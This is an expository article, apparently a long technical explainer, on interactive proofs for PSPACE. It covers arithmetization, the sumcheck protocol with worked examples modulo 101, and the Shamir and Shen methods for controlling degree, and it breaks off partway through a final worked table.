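# Interactive proofs for PSPACE and the computational burden on honest provers

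## Alternating claims and how an interactive proof checks them

An interactive proof lets a weak party, the verifier, check a claim made by a powerful party it does not trust, the prover. The verifier asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random, and accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) set out the definition. Adi Shamir proved that every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes an extremely long time. The lecture notes *IP = PSPACE* date his proof to December 1989.

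Shamir's theorem puts no limit on the prover's computation. A prover with a true claim may need exponential time to answer the verifier's questions, and later researchers have tried to reduce that time. This matters for AI because researchers have proposed checking AI systems' claims with related protocols, such as a debate between two provers before a human judge, and AI systems have limited computation.

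### A claim with three moves

Suppose the operator of a computer system claims that for every attack there is a patch such that every follow-up attack fails. Write x for the attack, y for the patch and z for the follow-up, and let each be a string of 20 bits, so that there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities for each. A known formula φ(x,y,z) decides every single case. It equals 1 if a system that suffered attack x and then received patch y withstands follow-up z, and 0 if it does not. Anyone can evaluate φ on a given triple quickly. In symbols, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there exists", the claim is

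∀x ∃y ∀z φ(x,y,z) = 1.

An alternating claim is one whose quantifiers switch between "for every" and "there exists". Their order can change whether the claim is true. "For every bit there is a bit that differs from it" is true, while "there is a bit that differs from every bit" is false. If the operator put the patch first and claimed that one patch stops every attack and every follow-up, the claim would be much stronger, but the evidence for it would be a single string of 20 bits. The evidence for the weaker claim is long because the patch may depend on the attack.

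The simplest way to check the claim is to go through every attack and look for a patch that survives all the follow-ups. This takes up to 2⁶⁰ evaluations of φ, or about 36 years at a billion evaluations per second.

Someone who already knows that the claim is true could hand over a table with one patch for each attack as evidence. The table would have 2²⁰ rows of 20 bits, or about 2.6 megabytes. The recipient would still have to test every patch in the table against every follow-up, which takes 2⁴⁰ evaluations, or about 18 minutes at the same speed. This is feasible only because the strings are short. With strings of 100 bits, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, too many for anyone to store or check.

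A sceptic who wants to refute the claim faces a similar problem. The negation is ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x,y,z) = 0, meaning that some attack exists for which every patch leaves an opening. The sceptic can name the attack in 20 bits, but must then supply a follow-up that breaks each of the 2²⁰ possible patches. Each row in this table of replies takes only one evaluation to check, but the table is as long as the table of patches. So neither side has a short witness in general.

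Logicians call the table of patches a Skolem function and the table of replies a Herbrand function. *Better Extension Variables in DQBF via Independence* (2025) gives the general rule that a quantified formula is true exactly when some Skolem functions satisfy it for all values of the "for every" variables, and false exactly when some Herbrand functions falsify it for all values of the "there exists" variables.

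A function can sometimes be written as a short recipe instead of a table. If "close the port that the attack came through" produces the right patch every time, a small circuit can replace a million rows. *The QBF Gallery* (2015), an evaluation of programs that solve quantified formulas, reports that the solver DepQBF produced proofs for 91 formulas, and that for about two thirds of them, two other tools extracted such functions as circuits and checked them. But a short recipe may not exist. Even if the recipient has one, they must check that it works for all 2⁴⁰ pairs of attack and follow-up, and there is no known way to do that in general with a short written proof.

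### Little memory, unlimited time

The exhaustive search is slow but needs very little memory. A program with three nested loops stores the current x, y and z in 60 bits, plus a few bits to record whether the current patch has held so far, and it overwrites each case with the next. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input (growing no faster than some fixed power of it) and no limit on time. The lecture notes *PSPACE* describe it as what one could compute with a feasible amount of hardware if time were unlimited.

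The standard example of a hardest problem in PSPACE is TQBF ("true quantified Boolean formulas"). The input is a formula in which a "for every" or a "there exists" governs each variable, and the task is to decide whether the formula is true. Each variable is one bit, so the running example is an instance with 60 variables. A recursive program solves TQBF by setting the first variable to 0, evaluating what remains, and then doing the same with 1. At least one of the two results must be true for a "there exists" variable, and both must be true for a "for every" variable. The recursion is only as deep as the number of variables, and the second evaluation can reuse the memory of the first.

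TQBF is "hardest" in the sense that a polynomial-time translation turns any instance of any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer to the instance is yes. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved this in the 1970s, as *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) recounts. An interactive proof for TQBF therefore gives one for every problem in PSPACE.

The running example does not use all of this strength. Its quantifiers switch twice, and would do so even if the strings grew from 20 bits to 2,000. Claims with a fixed number of switches make up the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and a claim with three blocks of quantifiers belongs to the third level. Covering all of PSPACE requires the number of switches to grow with the input. Fortnow explains the difference through a game in which two players take turns writing down bits and a fixed rule then determines the winner.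 Deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy is as hard as TQBF when the game may last any polynomial number of turns. Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan had suggested in 1976 that games are harder than puzzles because the initiative can pass back and forth between the players, a remark quoted at the start of the textbook chapter *Space complexity* (2012).

*Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (2020) studies a three-move problem that fits a framework for defending critical infrastructure. A defender vaccinates some nodes of a network, an attacker infects others, and the defender then protects some of the remaining nodes, with a budget for each move. Whether the defender can save a given number of nodes is an exists–for every–exists question, the same pattern as the sceptic's refutation above. The paper proves that this problem is as hard as any on its level of the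 hierarchy. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) shows that it stays this hard when every node has the same weight.

The class NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. If NP were equal to PSPACE, every true quantified formula would have such a certificate. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, so these certificates could exist in some form that nobody has thought of. The lecture notes *14.4. PSPACE-Complete Problems* discuss what they would look like, and give the apparent lack of any as part of the reason people conjecture that NP and PSPACE differ.

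### Replacing the table with a conversation

An interactive proof avoids the long table by letting the verifier ask. The verifier runs in time polynomial in the length of the claim and may toss coins. The honest prover is the strategy that the protocol prescribes for proving a true claim. A cheating prover is any strategy at all for getting the verifier to accept a false one. The protocol must give two guarantees:

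- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover leads the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no cheating prover leads the verifier to accept with probability more than 1/3.

Arora and Barak (2007) use these figures in *Computational Complexity*, and the probabilities are over the verifier's coin tosses only. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what program it runs, as long as it trusts the randomness of its own coins. The definition is also one-sided, because it requires the prover to be able to prove true claims but doesn't require anyone to be able to refute false ones.

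The constants 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention, because repetition can make the error arbitrarily small. The verifier runs the protocol m times with fresh coins and takes the majority outcome. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong majority is at most e^(−m/18), so 360 runs bring it below one in 400 million. If the honest prover never fails on a true claim, the verifier can instead reject as soon as one run fails. A cheating prover then has to pass every run, and 20 runs reduce its chance of success from 1/3 to less than one in three billion.

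A small protocol of Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson from 1987 illustrates the definition. The prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no renumbering of the nodes turns one into the other. This is a "for every" claim about n! renumberings of n nodes, and nobody knows a short certificate for it. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks by a coin toss, shuffles its node numbers, sends the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same up to renumbering, the shuffled copy reveals nothing about the coin toss, and even an all-powerful prover can only guess. Two rounds bring the error to 1/4, and twenty bring it below one in a million. Mennicke (2026), in *Interactive Proof Systems*, finds it odd that the verifier is convinced without learning anything about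 why the claim is true, and could not go on to convince anybody else.

Without the verifier's random coins, an interactive proof reduces to a written one. The verifier's questions then follow a fixed rule, so the prover can work them all out in advance and write down the entire conversation as a certificate that anyone can check. Arora and Barak use this argument to show that interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier cover exactly NP, however many rounds they run.

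### Why a random point exposes a false polynomial

For alternating claims, the random questions are about polynomials, and the arithmetic takes place in a finite field. A field is a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual rules. The integers from 0 to 100 form a field if one replaces every result by its remainder on division by 101. In this arithmetic, 60 + 70 = 29, 20 × 30 = 95 and 3 − 5 = 99. The fraction 1/2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves remainder 1. Division always works here because 101 is prime. It can fail when the modulus is not prime. For example, one cannot divide by 2 modulo 100, because no number multiplied by 2 gives 1.

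Over a field, a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable t has at most d roots, because each root a contributes a factor (t − a) and the polynomial can have at most d such factors. This bound can fail over the integers modulo 100, which are not a field; there, t² − 1 has the four roots 1, 49, 51 and 99. If p and q are different polynomials of degree at most d over a field F, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so they agree on at most d points. A verifier that picks a point r at random from F therefore finds p(r) ≠ q(r) with probability at least 1 − d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements of the field.

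For instance, modulo 101 the polynomials 3t² + 5t + 1 and 2t² + 14t + 88 both equal 23 at t = 2 and 82 at t = 7. They differ at the other 99 points, so checking one random point reveals the difference with probability 99/101, or about 98%. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, the chance of missing it drops below one in 10¹⁸.

If two tables of 2²⁰ patches differ in a single row, checking one random row reveals the difference about one time in a million. But a polynomial of degree less than 2²⁰ can pass through all the entries of such a table, and in the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, the polynomials for the two tables agree at fewer than a 2⁻⁴¹ fraction of the points. However, computing even one value of this polynomial requires the whole table, so the verifier has to get such values from the prover and needs some way to check them.

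Since φ depends on 60 bits, the protocols need the same fact for polynomials in many variables. The degree of a term is then the sum of its exponents, so that x²y has degree 3, and the total degree of a polynomial is the largest degree among its terms. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that if g is a nonzero polynomial in m variables of total degree d over F, and one picks the values r₁, …, rₘ independently and at random from F, then

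Pr[g(r₁, …, rₘ) = 0] ≤ d/|F|.

Two different polynomials of total degree at most d therefore agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, however many variables they have. For example, the product xy modulo 101 has degree 2 but is zero at 201 points, because it is zero whenever x or y is zero. Those 201 points are 1.97% of the 10,201 points in total, just under the bound of 2/101, or 1.98%.

The proof goes by induction on the number of variables. Let k be the highest power of the first variable in g, and let h be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies that power. The total degree of h is at most d − k, so random values for the other variables make h zero with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If h is not zero, g becomes a polynomial of degree k in the first variable alone, and a random value makes it zero with probability at most k/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

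### Three budgets

Each party to an interactive proof has its own limit on computation. The verifier's limit must be low, since otherwise it would have no reason to ask the prover for help. In the running example, the verifier cannot read a table of 2²⁰ rows, let alone evaluate 2⁶⁰ cases.

Unless stated otherwise, a cheating prover has unlimited computing power. Soundness then rests on counting points in a field, so a faster computer does not help the prover cheat. Some protocols are sound only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time, usually because they rely on cryptography that a more powerful prover could break.

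The definition also places no limit on the honest prover's computation, which is less desirable. An honest prover must determine whether the claim is true, which can take 2⁶⁰ evaluations of φ by exhaustive search, and then answer the verifier's questions. Those questions concern values of polynomials at random points of a large field, where the variables are no longer bits and don't represent attacks or patches. Knowing a good patch for every attack therefore doesn't give the prover the answers. Computing them takes additional work, which can be much greater than the work of deciding the claim.

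## The sumcheck protocol for verifying a sum over exponentially many cases

A verifier can catch a false polynomial by checking it at a random field point, but the operator's φ is a logical formula over bits. Arithmetization rewrites a formula as a polynomial over a finite field that agrees with it whenever every variable is 0 or 1. The sumcheck protocol then lets a verifier check how many of the 2ⁿ settings of n bits satisfy the formula, without going through them. The protocol grew out of work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan in late 1989, and Shamir's proof builds on it.

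### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Three rules cover every formula without quantifiers:

- a AND b becomes ab.
- NOT a becomes 1 − a.
- a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

The rule for OR follows from the other two, because "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)", which becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This multiplies out to a + b − ab, but Anup Rao warns against the expanded form in his lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*. It uses a and b twice each, so the polynomial for a formula with many nested ORs could double in length at every level. The unexpanded form uses each once, which keeps the polynomial about as long as the formula.

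Take the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃). The rules give

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)] · [1 − x₁(1 − x₃)].

When its inputs are bits, g equals 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, so summing g over all eight assignments counts the satisfying ones. Four assignments satisfy this formula. If x₁ = 0, then x₂ must be 1 and x₃ can be 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, then x₃ must be 1 and x₂ can be 0 or 1. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is the problem #SAT (pronounced "sharp SAT").

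Anyone with the formula can evaluate g at any point of the field in one pass, including points such as x₁ = 10 that don't correspond to truth values. The degree of g in a variable is at most the number of times it occurs in the formula, here 2 for x₁ and 1 for each of the others. Arithmetic modulo a prime p only determines the count up to multiples of p, so the protocol needs a prime larger than 2ⁿ. The prime 101 is large enough for this example, and 2⁶¹ − 1 is large enough for the operator's 60 bits.

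### One variable at a time

Marius Minea's lecture slides *IP = PSPACE* start with a protocol that uses no polynomials. The prover states the total count, then the counts with x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, and the verifier checks that these two add up to the total. The prover splits each of them again by x₂, and so on. A prover that lied about the total must lie about at least one of the two parts, so every level contains a false number. The verifier finds it at the bottom level by evaluating the formula, but that level has 2ⁿ numbers.

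Following only one branch, chosen by a coin toss at each level, would save the verifier work but rarely catch a cheating prover. The prover can put the whole error into one branch each time, so the verifier catches it only if all n coin tosses lead to the false branch. For 60 variables, this happens about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The prover replaces the two counts with a polynomial in x₁ whose values at 0 and 1 are those counts, and the verifier continues the check at a random point of the whole field. A false polynomial of low degree differs from the correct one at almost every point, so the prover can no longer confine the error to one branch.

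The full protocol has n rounds. The prover first claims that the sum of g over all 0/1 inputs is C. When round i begins, the verifier has already fixed the first i − 1 variables to random field elements r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁. Then:

1. The prover sends a polynomial sᵢ in one variable. The honest prover computes it as sᵢ(X) = Σ g(r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, X, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ), where the sum runs over all 0/1 values of the variables after xᵢ.
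2. The verifier checks that the degree of sᵢ is at most the degree of g in xᵢ, and that sᵢ(0) + sᵢ(1) = sᵢ₋₁(rᵢ₋₁). In the first round, C stands on the right-hand side. If either check fails, the verifier rejects.
3. The verifier picks rᵢ at random from the field and sends it to the prover.

After the last round, the verifier evaluates g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if the result equals sₙ(rₙ). Each round reduces a claim about a sum to a claim about one with half as many terms, until only one term is left. An honest prover with a true claim always passes every check, because adding sᵢ(0) and sᵢ(1) completes the sum over xᵢ and gives the previously claimed value.

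### An honest run and a lie

In the example, the honest prover claims 4. Summing the first bracket of g over x₂ gives 1 + x₁, and summing the second over x₃ gives 2 − x₁, so the first message is

s₁ = (1 + x₁)(2 − x₁) = 2 + x₁ − x₁².

The values of s₁ at 0 and 1 are both 2, which add up to 4. The verifier draws r₁ = 10. Modulo 101, s₁(10) = −88 = 13, so the prover must show that g(10, x₂, x₃) sums to 13 over the four 0/1 assignments to x₂ and x₃. It sends s₂ = 21 + 72x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21 + 93 = 114 = 13. The verifier draws r₂ = 5, and the prover must then justify the value s₂(5) = 78. It sends s₃ = 12 + 54x₃, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 + 66 = 78. The verifier draws r₃ = 20 and finds that s₃(20) = 82. It then computes g(10, 5, 20) from the formula, also gets 82, and accepts.

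Now let the prover claim 5. It can't send the correct s₁, because 2 + 2 is not 5. It needs a different polynomial of degree at most 2 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and 2 + 3x₁ − 2x₁² is as good a choice as any. This differs from s₁ by x₁(2 − x₁), which is zero at 0 and at 2. If the verifier happened to draw 0 or 2, the remaining claim would be true and the prover could finish honestly. The other 99 points leave it with a new false claim to defend. With the same random points as before, the run goes like this:

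| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random point | Prover's value there | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 3x₁ − 2x₁² | 2 + 3 = 5 | 10 | 34 | 13 |
| 2 | 21 + 93x₂ | 21 + 13 = 34 | 5 | 82 | 78 |
| 3 | 12 + 58x₃ | 12 + 70 = 82 | 20 | 61 | 82 |

All three round checks pass. The verifier then evaluates g(10, 5, 20), gets 82 instead of 61, and rejects. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, describes the same pattern in the original protocol of Lund and his co-authors, where one lie forces the prover to lie about smaller and smaller problems until it reaches one the verifier can check. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) shows why the final evaluation is essential with an even smaller example modulo 7, in which a prover sends a wrong polynomial that passes its round check and only the evaluation at the end exposes it.

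In each of rounds 2 and 3, one of the 101 points the verifier could pick would have let the prover escape detection. The prover's overall chance of escaping was therefore 1 − (99/101)(100/101)², or 3.9%, and no other strategy does better.

The degree check is just as important, because without it the prover could send s₁ + 1 − x¹⁰⁰ in the first round. Modulo 101, x¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every x except 0, so this polynomial agrees with s₁ at 100 of the 101 points. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. The order of the messages also matters, because a prover that knew r₁ in advance could choose a polynomial of degree 2 that agrees with s₁ at r₁.

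### Why a false claim rarely survives

Suppose C is not the true sum, and let d be the largest degree of g in any one variable. Let tᵢ be the polynomial that the cheating prover sends in round i, and let sᵢ be the correct polynomial given the random values chosen so far. We call round i lucky for the prover if tᵢ and sᵢ are different polynomials but tᵢ(rᵢ) = sᵢ(rᵢ).

If no round is lucky, the verifier rejects. Suppose the claim at the start of round i is false, as it is in round 1. The correct sᵢ would fail the check, because sᵢ(0) + sᵢ(1) is the true value of the sum, not the claimed one. So the prover must send some tᵢ ≠ sᵢ to avoid rejection. The round is not lucky, so tᵢ(rᵢ) ≠ sᵢ(rᵢ), and the claim at the start of the next round is also false. After round n, tₙ(rₙ) ≠ g(r₁, …, rₙ), so the final check fails.

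A single round is lucky with probability at most d/|F|. The prover has to commit to tᵢ before the verifier draws rᵢ, and if tᵢ differs from sᵢ, the two agree on at most d points. Adding up over n rounds,

Pr[the verifier accepts a false claim] ≤ nd/|F|.

The bound for the example is 6/101. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, states a sharper bound that adds up the degrees of the individual variables instead of multiplying the largest degree by n. For the example, this gives (2 + 1 + 1)/101, close to the exact 3.9%. The degrees add up to at most the number of places where variables occur in the formula, so a formula with 10,000 such places has an error below one in 200 trillion over the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements.

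*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of soundness. Its bound uses the total degree of g, which is 4 in the example, so the bound there is a looser 12/101. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) imports that theorem into a proof about a larger protocol and adds the textbook version, which uses a separate degree for each variable.

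### Proving that nothing satisfies a formula

A formula is unsatisfiable if every assignment makes it false. No short certificate of unsatisfiability is known in general, but a prover can establish it by running the sumcheck protocol with C = 0. The class coNP consists of the problems whose no-answers have short certificates. Every problem in coNP can be efficiently reduced to unsatisfiability, so every problem in coNP has an interactive proof.

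In the running example, the recipient can use sumcheck to check a recipe for choosing patches. Suppose the operator writes the recipe as a formula f that computes the patch from the attack. The claim is then that φ(x, f(x), z) = 1 for every attack x and follow-up z, or equivalently that no pair satisfies NOT φ(x, f(x), z). The recipient checks this through a 40-round conversation and evaluates one polynomial at one point, instead of testing all 2⁴⁰ pairs.

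The result surprised theorists, who had generally believed that interactive proofs reached little further than NP and that the hardest problems in coNP had none (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*). Babai, who had introduced one of the two original versions of interactive proofs, had also found this plausible. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle, a black box that answers questions, such that some coNP problems about it have no interactive proof. The sumcheck protocol does not contradict their result, because its verifier reads the formula and evaluates it at field points. A black box that only answers questions about bits cannot be evaluated this way.

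The protocol that Lund and colleagues published verifies the permanent of a matrix. For an N × N matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent counts the ways to pair each row with a different column so that every chosen entry is 1. The verifier reduces a claim about one matrix to claims about smaller ones. It then merges two claims into one by picking a random point on the line through the two matrices. The permanent is a low-degree polynomial along that line. Theorems of Leslie Valiant and Seinosuke Toda reduce every problem in the polynomial hierarchy to computing permanents, so the whole hierarchy has interactive proofs. This already covers the operator's three-move claim, but indirectly, because the prover answers questions about matrices that the reduction produces. László Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, then arithmetized formulas directly.

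Lund and colleagues note that the number of rounds in a protocol for coNP can be reduced by a constant factor. But a theorem of Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos, which Wu discusses in *The sum-check protocol*, implies that if the same number of rounds were enough for inputs of every length, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Few complexity theorists expect that, so the number of rounds probably has to grow with the length of the input.

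### What the two sides compute

The verifier has little work to do. A polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 numbers to describe, so in the example the prover sends 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 numbers. For the patch recipe, if variables occur 10,000 times in the formula, the messages contain at most 10,040 numbers of 61 bits, or about 77 kilobytes. Besides reading the messages, the verifier only has to check each one and evaluate the formula once.

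In round i the prover has to compute dᵢ + 1 values of sᵢ, where dᵢ is the degree of g in xᵢ, and each value is a sum of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ terms. In the example this takes 12 evaluations of g in the first round, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, compared with 8 for just counting the satisfying assignments. Because the number of terms halves each round, all the rounds together take fewer than (d + 1)·2ⁿ evaluations if every dᵢ is at most d. If the degrees are equal, the first round takes about half of the evaluations.

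Evaluating g from scratch for each term repeats a lot of arithmetic, which the prover can avoid with tables. Thaler, in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, describes the standard method for a product of factors that each have degree at most 1 in every variable, like the two brackets of g. The prover starts with one table per factor, listing its values on all 2ⁿ assignments. When the verifier sends r₁, the prover combines the entries for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 in pairs:

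A[x] ← A[0, x] + r₁(A[1, x] − A[0, x]).

This is the value at r₁ of the straight line through the two entries, and it is exact because the factor has degree at most 1 in x₁. The new table is half as long and contains everything the prover needs for round 2.

In the table for the first bracket of g, the entries with x₂ = 0 are 0 when x₁ = 0 and 1 when x₁ = 1, so setting x₁ to r₁ = 10 combines them into 0 + 10·(1 − 0) = 10. The entries with x₂ = 1 are both 1, so they combine into 1. In the second bracket's table, the entry for x₃ = 0 becomes 1 + 10·(0 − 1) = −9 = 92, and the entry for x₃ = 1 stays 1. The prover then computes s₂(0) = 10·(92 + 1) = 930 = 21 and s₂(1) = 1·(92 + 1) = 93, the same values as in the honest run above.

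When each term of the original sum is a product of two factors, the prover does at most 4.5 multiplications per term across all rounds, by Thaler's count, ignoring additions and doublings. If the prover instead went back to the original tables in every round, each round would take about 2ⁿ steps, and the total time would be roughly n times as long. Thaler finds that this method can still be faster in the early rounds over some fields, because most of its multiplications involve small numbers that computers multiply quickly. *zkDuel* (2026), a study of sumcheck provers on graphics processors, uses the same table-halving method, since a processor can combine many pairs of entries at once.

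So a prover that would have counted by exhaustive search anyway can also prove the result with only a modest factor more time. But the tables take memory. With 60 variables, each one starts with 2⁶⁰ entries, about nine exabytes at eight bytes per entry. A program that recomputes every term from the formula needs hardly any memory but takes more time. Both methods go through exponentially many terms even when the answer is zero and a clever solver could have found out much faster that nothing satisfies the formula.

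## Shamir's theorem that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof

The sumcheck protocol verifies the number of good triples (x, y, z), but the operator's claim depends on which triples are good. A million good triples could include a working patch for every attack, or they could leave one attack with no patch. To check the claim directly, a protocol must also turn the quantifiers into arithmetic.

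### Quantifiers as products

A "for every" over one bit is an AND of two cases, and a "there exists" is an OR of two cases. The rules for AND and OR therefore carry over:

- ∀x p(x) becomes p(0)·p(1).
- ∃x p(x) becomes 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)).

If p contains other variables, the result is a polynomial in those variables. Applying the rules to all 60 variables of the running example, from the innermost quantifier outwards, leaves a single number: 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, points out that the protocol can work modulo a prime of any size, because 0 and 1 stay different modulo every prime. Sumcheck needed a prime larger than the largest possible count.

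Take the claim that for every bit x there is a bit y with x = y. The polynomial xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) is 1 when the two bits are equal and 0 when they differ. At y = 0 it is 1 − x, and at y = 1 it is x, so the "there exists" gives

1 − (1 − (1 − x))(1 − x) = 1 − x(1 − x) = 1 − x + x².

This equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The "for every" multiplies the two values and gives 1, so the claim is true.

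With the quantifiers swapped, the claim is that some bit y equals every bit x. The "for every" is now evaluated first and gives (1 − y)·y = y − y². This is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so the "there exists" gives 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0, and the claim is false.

The obvious protocol removes the quantifiers one at a time from the left, as sumcheck removes sums. For a "for every", the prover sends the polynomial s obtained by dropping that quantifier, and the verifier checks the product s(0)·s(1) instead of the sum. The verifier then sets the quantifier's variable to a random value and continues.

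### Why the messages become too long

Adding two polynomials never raises the degree, but multiplying them can double it. In the example, the polynomial for x = y has degree 1 in x, and quantifying over y raises that degree to 2. The first variable of the running example has 59 quantifiers to its right, so the degree in that variable can grow by a factor of 2⁵⁹.

This can happen even when the quantifiers don't affect the claim. Suppose the formula is just "x", with 59 "for every" quantifiers over variables that it doesn't mention. Each quantifier squares the polynomial, which turns x into x², then x⁴, and finally x to the power 2⁵⁹. This polynomial is easy to write down, but a typical one of the same degree has about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ coefficients. At 61 bits each, a first message listing them would be 4.4 exabytes long.

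So the protocol fails even for an honest prover with a true claim, because the verifier can't read the message. Soundness also fails. The chance that a false polynomial escapes detection at a random point is at most its degree divided by the size of the field. If φ has degree 4 in the first variable, this bound exceeds 1 in the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. A larger field would restore soundness but make the message even longer.

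### Four weeks in 1989

Before the breakthroughs of late 1989, Babai had conjectured that one random question and one answer could replace any longer conversation, according to O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem*. On November 27, 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few colleagues a proof that a verifier can check permanents by questioning several provers who cannot talk to each other.

Fortnow wanted to know whether one prover was enough, and he worked on the question in Chicago with Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff. In *Breaking Walls*, Fortnow (2009) remembers Lund walking into his office to ask why his protocol for the permanent didn't work, when it did. They e-mailed the result on December 13. By Babai's account, it went to about three dozen people, including Shamir, and at least a dozen researchers probably began trying to extend it to all of PSPACE, knowing that the first announcement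 would end the race. Babai and Fortnow had a way to arithmetize formulas, but the degree grew exponentially, which stopped them at unbounded alternation.

Shamir solved this in less than two weeks. His e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE" arrived on December 26. His paper, *IP = PSPACE*, appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in October 1992, alongside the paper by Lund and his co-authors and a three-page note in which Alexander Shen simplified the proof.

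### Shamir's repair

Shamir's own arithmetization differs slightly from the one above. He turned "there exists" into the sum p(0) + p(1) and kept the product for "for every". He also allowed NOT only directly in front of a variable and treated OR as a sum, so a true formula gets a positive value and a false one gets 0. In his version, only the "for every" quantifiers can double the degree.

To stop the doubling from accumulating, Shamir gave the variables new names. Right after each "for every", the rewritten formula introduces a copy of every earlier variable, states that the copy equals the original, and uses only the copy from then on. If x, y and z are single bits,

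∀x ∃y ∀z φ(x, y, z)

becomes

∀x ∃y ∀z ∃x′ ∃y′ (x′ = x) AND (y′ = y) AND φ(x′, y′, z). 

No variable comes before ∀x, so the only copies come after ∀z. The new formula is true exactly when the old one is. Each variable now passes through at most one product before a copy replaces it. Johannes Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* shows that this keeps every degree below about twice the length of the rewritten formula. Babai notes that the rewriting at most squares the original length. In the running example, the rewriting adds 1,180 copies for the 40 "for every" bits.

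Sums cause another problem, because the value of a true formula can be enormous. Mittmann's example begins with k − 1 "for every" quantifiers, followed by "there is a bit that is 1 or not 1". The sum at the end is 2, and the product for each "for every" squares it, so the formula's value is 2 to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 60, that is about 2⁵⁹ binary digits. The protocol therefore has to work modulo a prime, but if the prime divides the value, a true claim looks false.

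A suitable prime always exists. A formula of length n has a value of at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and there are more than 2ⁿ primes between 2ⁿ and 2³ⁿ. If all of these primes divided a positive value, their product would too, but the product is larger than the value can be. The prover picks the prime, and the verifier checks that it is prime and in the right range. A cheating prover can't benefit from picking the prime, because a false formula has the value 0 modulo every prime.

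### Shen's linearization operator

Shen left the formula alone and lowered the degree of the polynomials instead. His operator L replaces a polynomial in x by the straight line through its values at 0 and 1:

Lₓ p = (1 − x)·p(0) + x·p(1).

The result has degree at most 1 in x and agrees with p when x is 0 or 1, the only values the quantifiers use. The operation turns x to the power 2⁵⁹ back into x. In the small example, it turns 1 − x + x² into the constant 1, and with the quantifiers swapped, it turns y − y² into 0.

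After each quantifier, the protocol linearizes every variable that is still present. With g for the polynomial of the quantifier-free formula, the full expression is

∀x₁ L₁ ∃x₂ L₁L₂ ∀x₃ L₁L₂L₃ … Qₙxₙ L₁L₂…Lₙ g,

where Qₙ is the last quantifier. The operators act from right to left. Each quantifier receives a polynomial of degree at most 1 in every variable and produces one of degree at most 2, which the next group of L operators brings back to 1. The verifier never sees these polynomials in full and can't trust the prover to linearize them correctly, so each L needs a round of its own.

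### One operator at a time

The conversation removes the operators from left to right. At every stage the prover defends a claim that the remaining expression has the value v when certain variables take the random values chosen so far. Let p be the polynomial that remains without the leftmost operator, and let xᵢ be the variable that this operator acts on. The prover sends a polynomial s in xᵢ alone, which should be p with the random values filled in for the other variables. The verifier checks its degree and then one equation, in the form that Beame and Lowd (2004), in *IP, PH, and PSPACE*, give:

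| Operator | Verifier's check |
|---|---|
| ∀xᵢ | s(0)·s(1) = v |
| ∃xᵢ | 1 − (1 − s(0))(1 − s(1)) = v |
| Lᵢ | (1 − rᵢ)·s(0) + rᵢ·s(1) = v |

If the check succeeds, the verifier picks a random value for xᵢ and sets v to the value of s at that point. At a quantifier, this is the first random value for xᵢ. At an L, xᵢ already has a value rᵢ, which the verifier uses in the check and then replaces with the new one. When no operators are left, the verifier evaluates g itself.

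For "every x has an equal y", the expression is ∀x Lₓ ∃y Lₓ L_y g, with g = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). An honest run modulo 101 starts from v = 1:

| Operator | Prover sends | Check | Random value | New v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x | 1 | 1·1 = 1 | x = 10 | 1 |
| Lₓ | 1 − x + x² | (−9)·1 + 10·1 = 1 | x = 5 | 21 |
| ∃y | 97 + 9y | 1 − (1 − 97)(1 − 5) = 21 | y = 20 | 75 |
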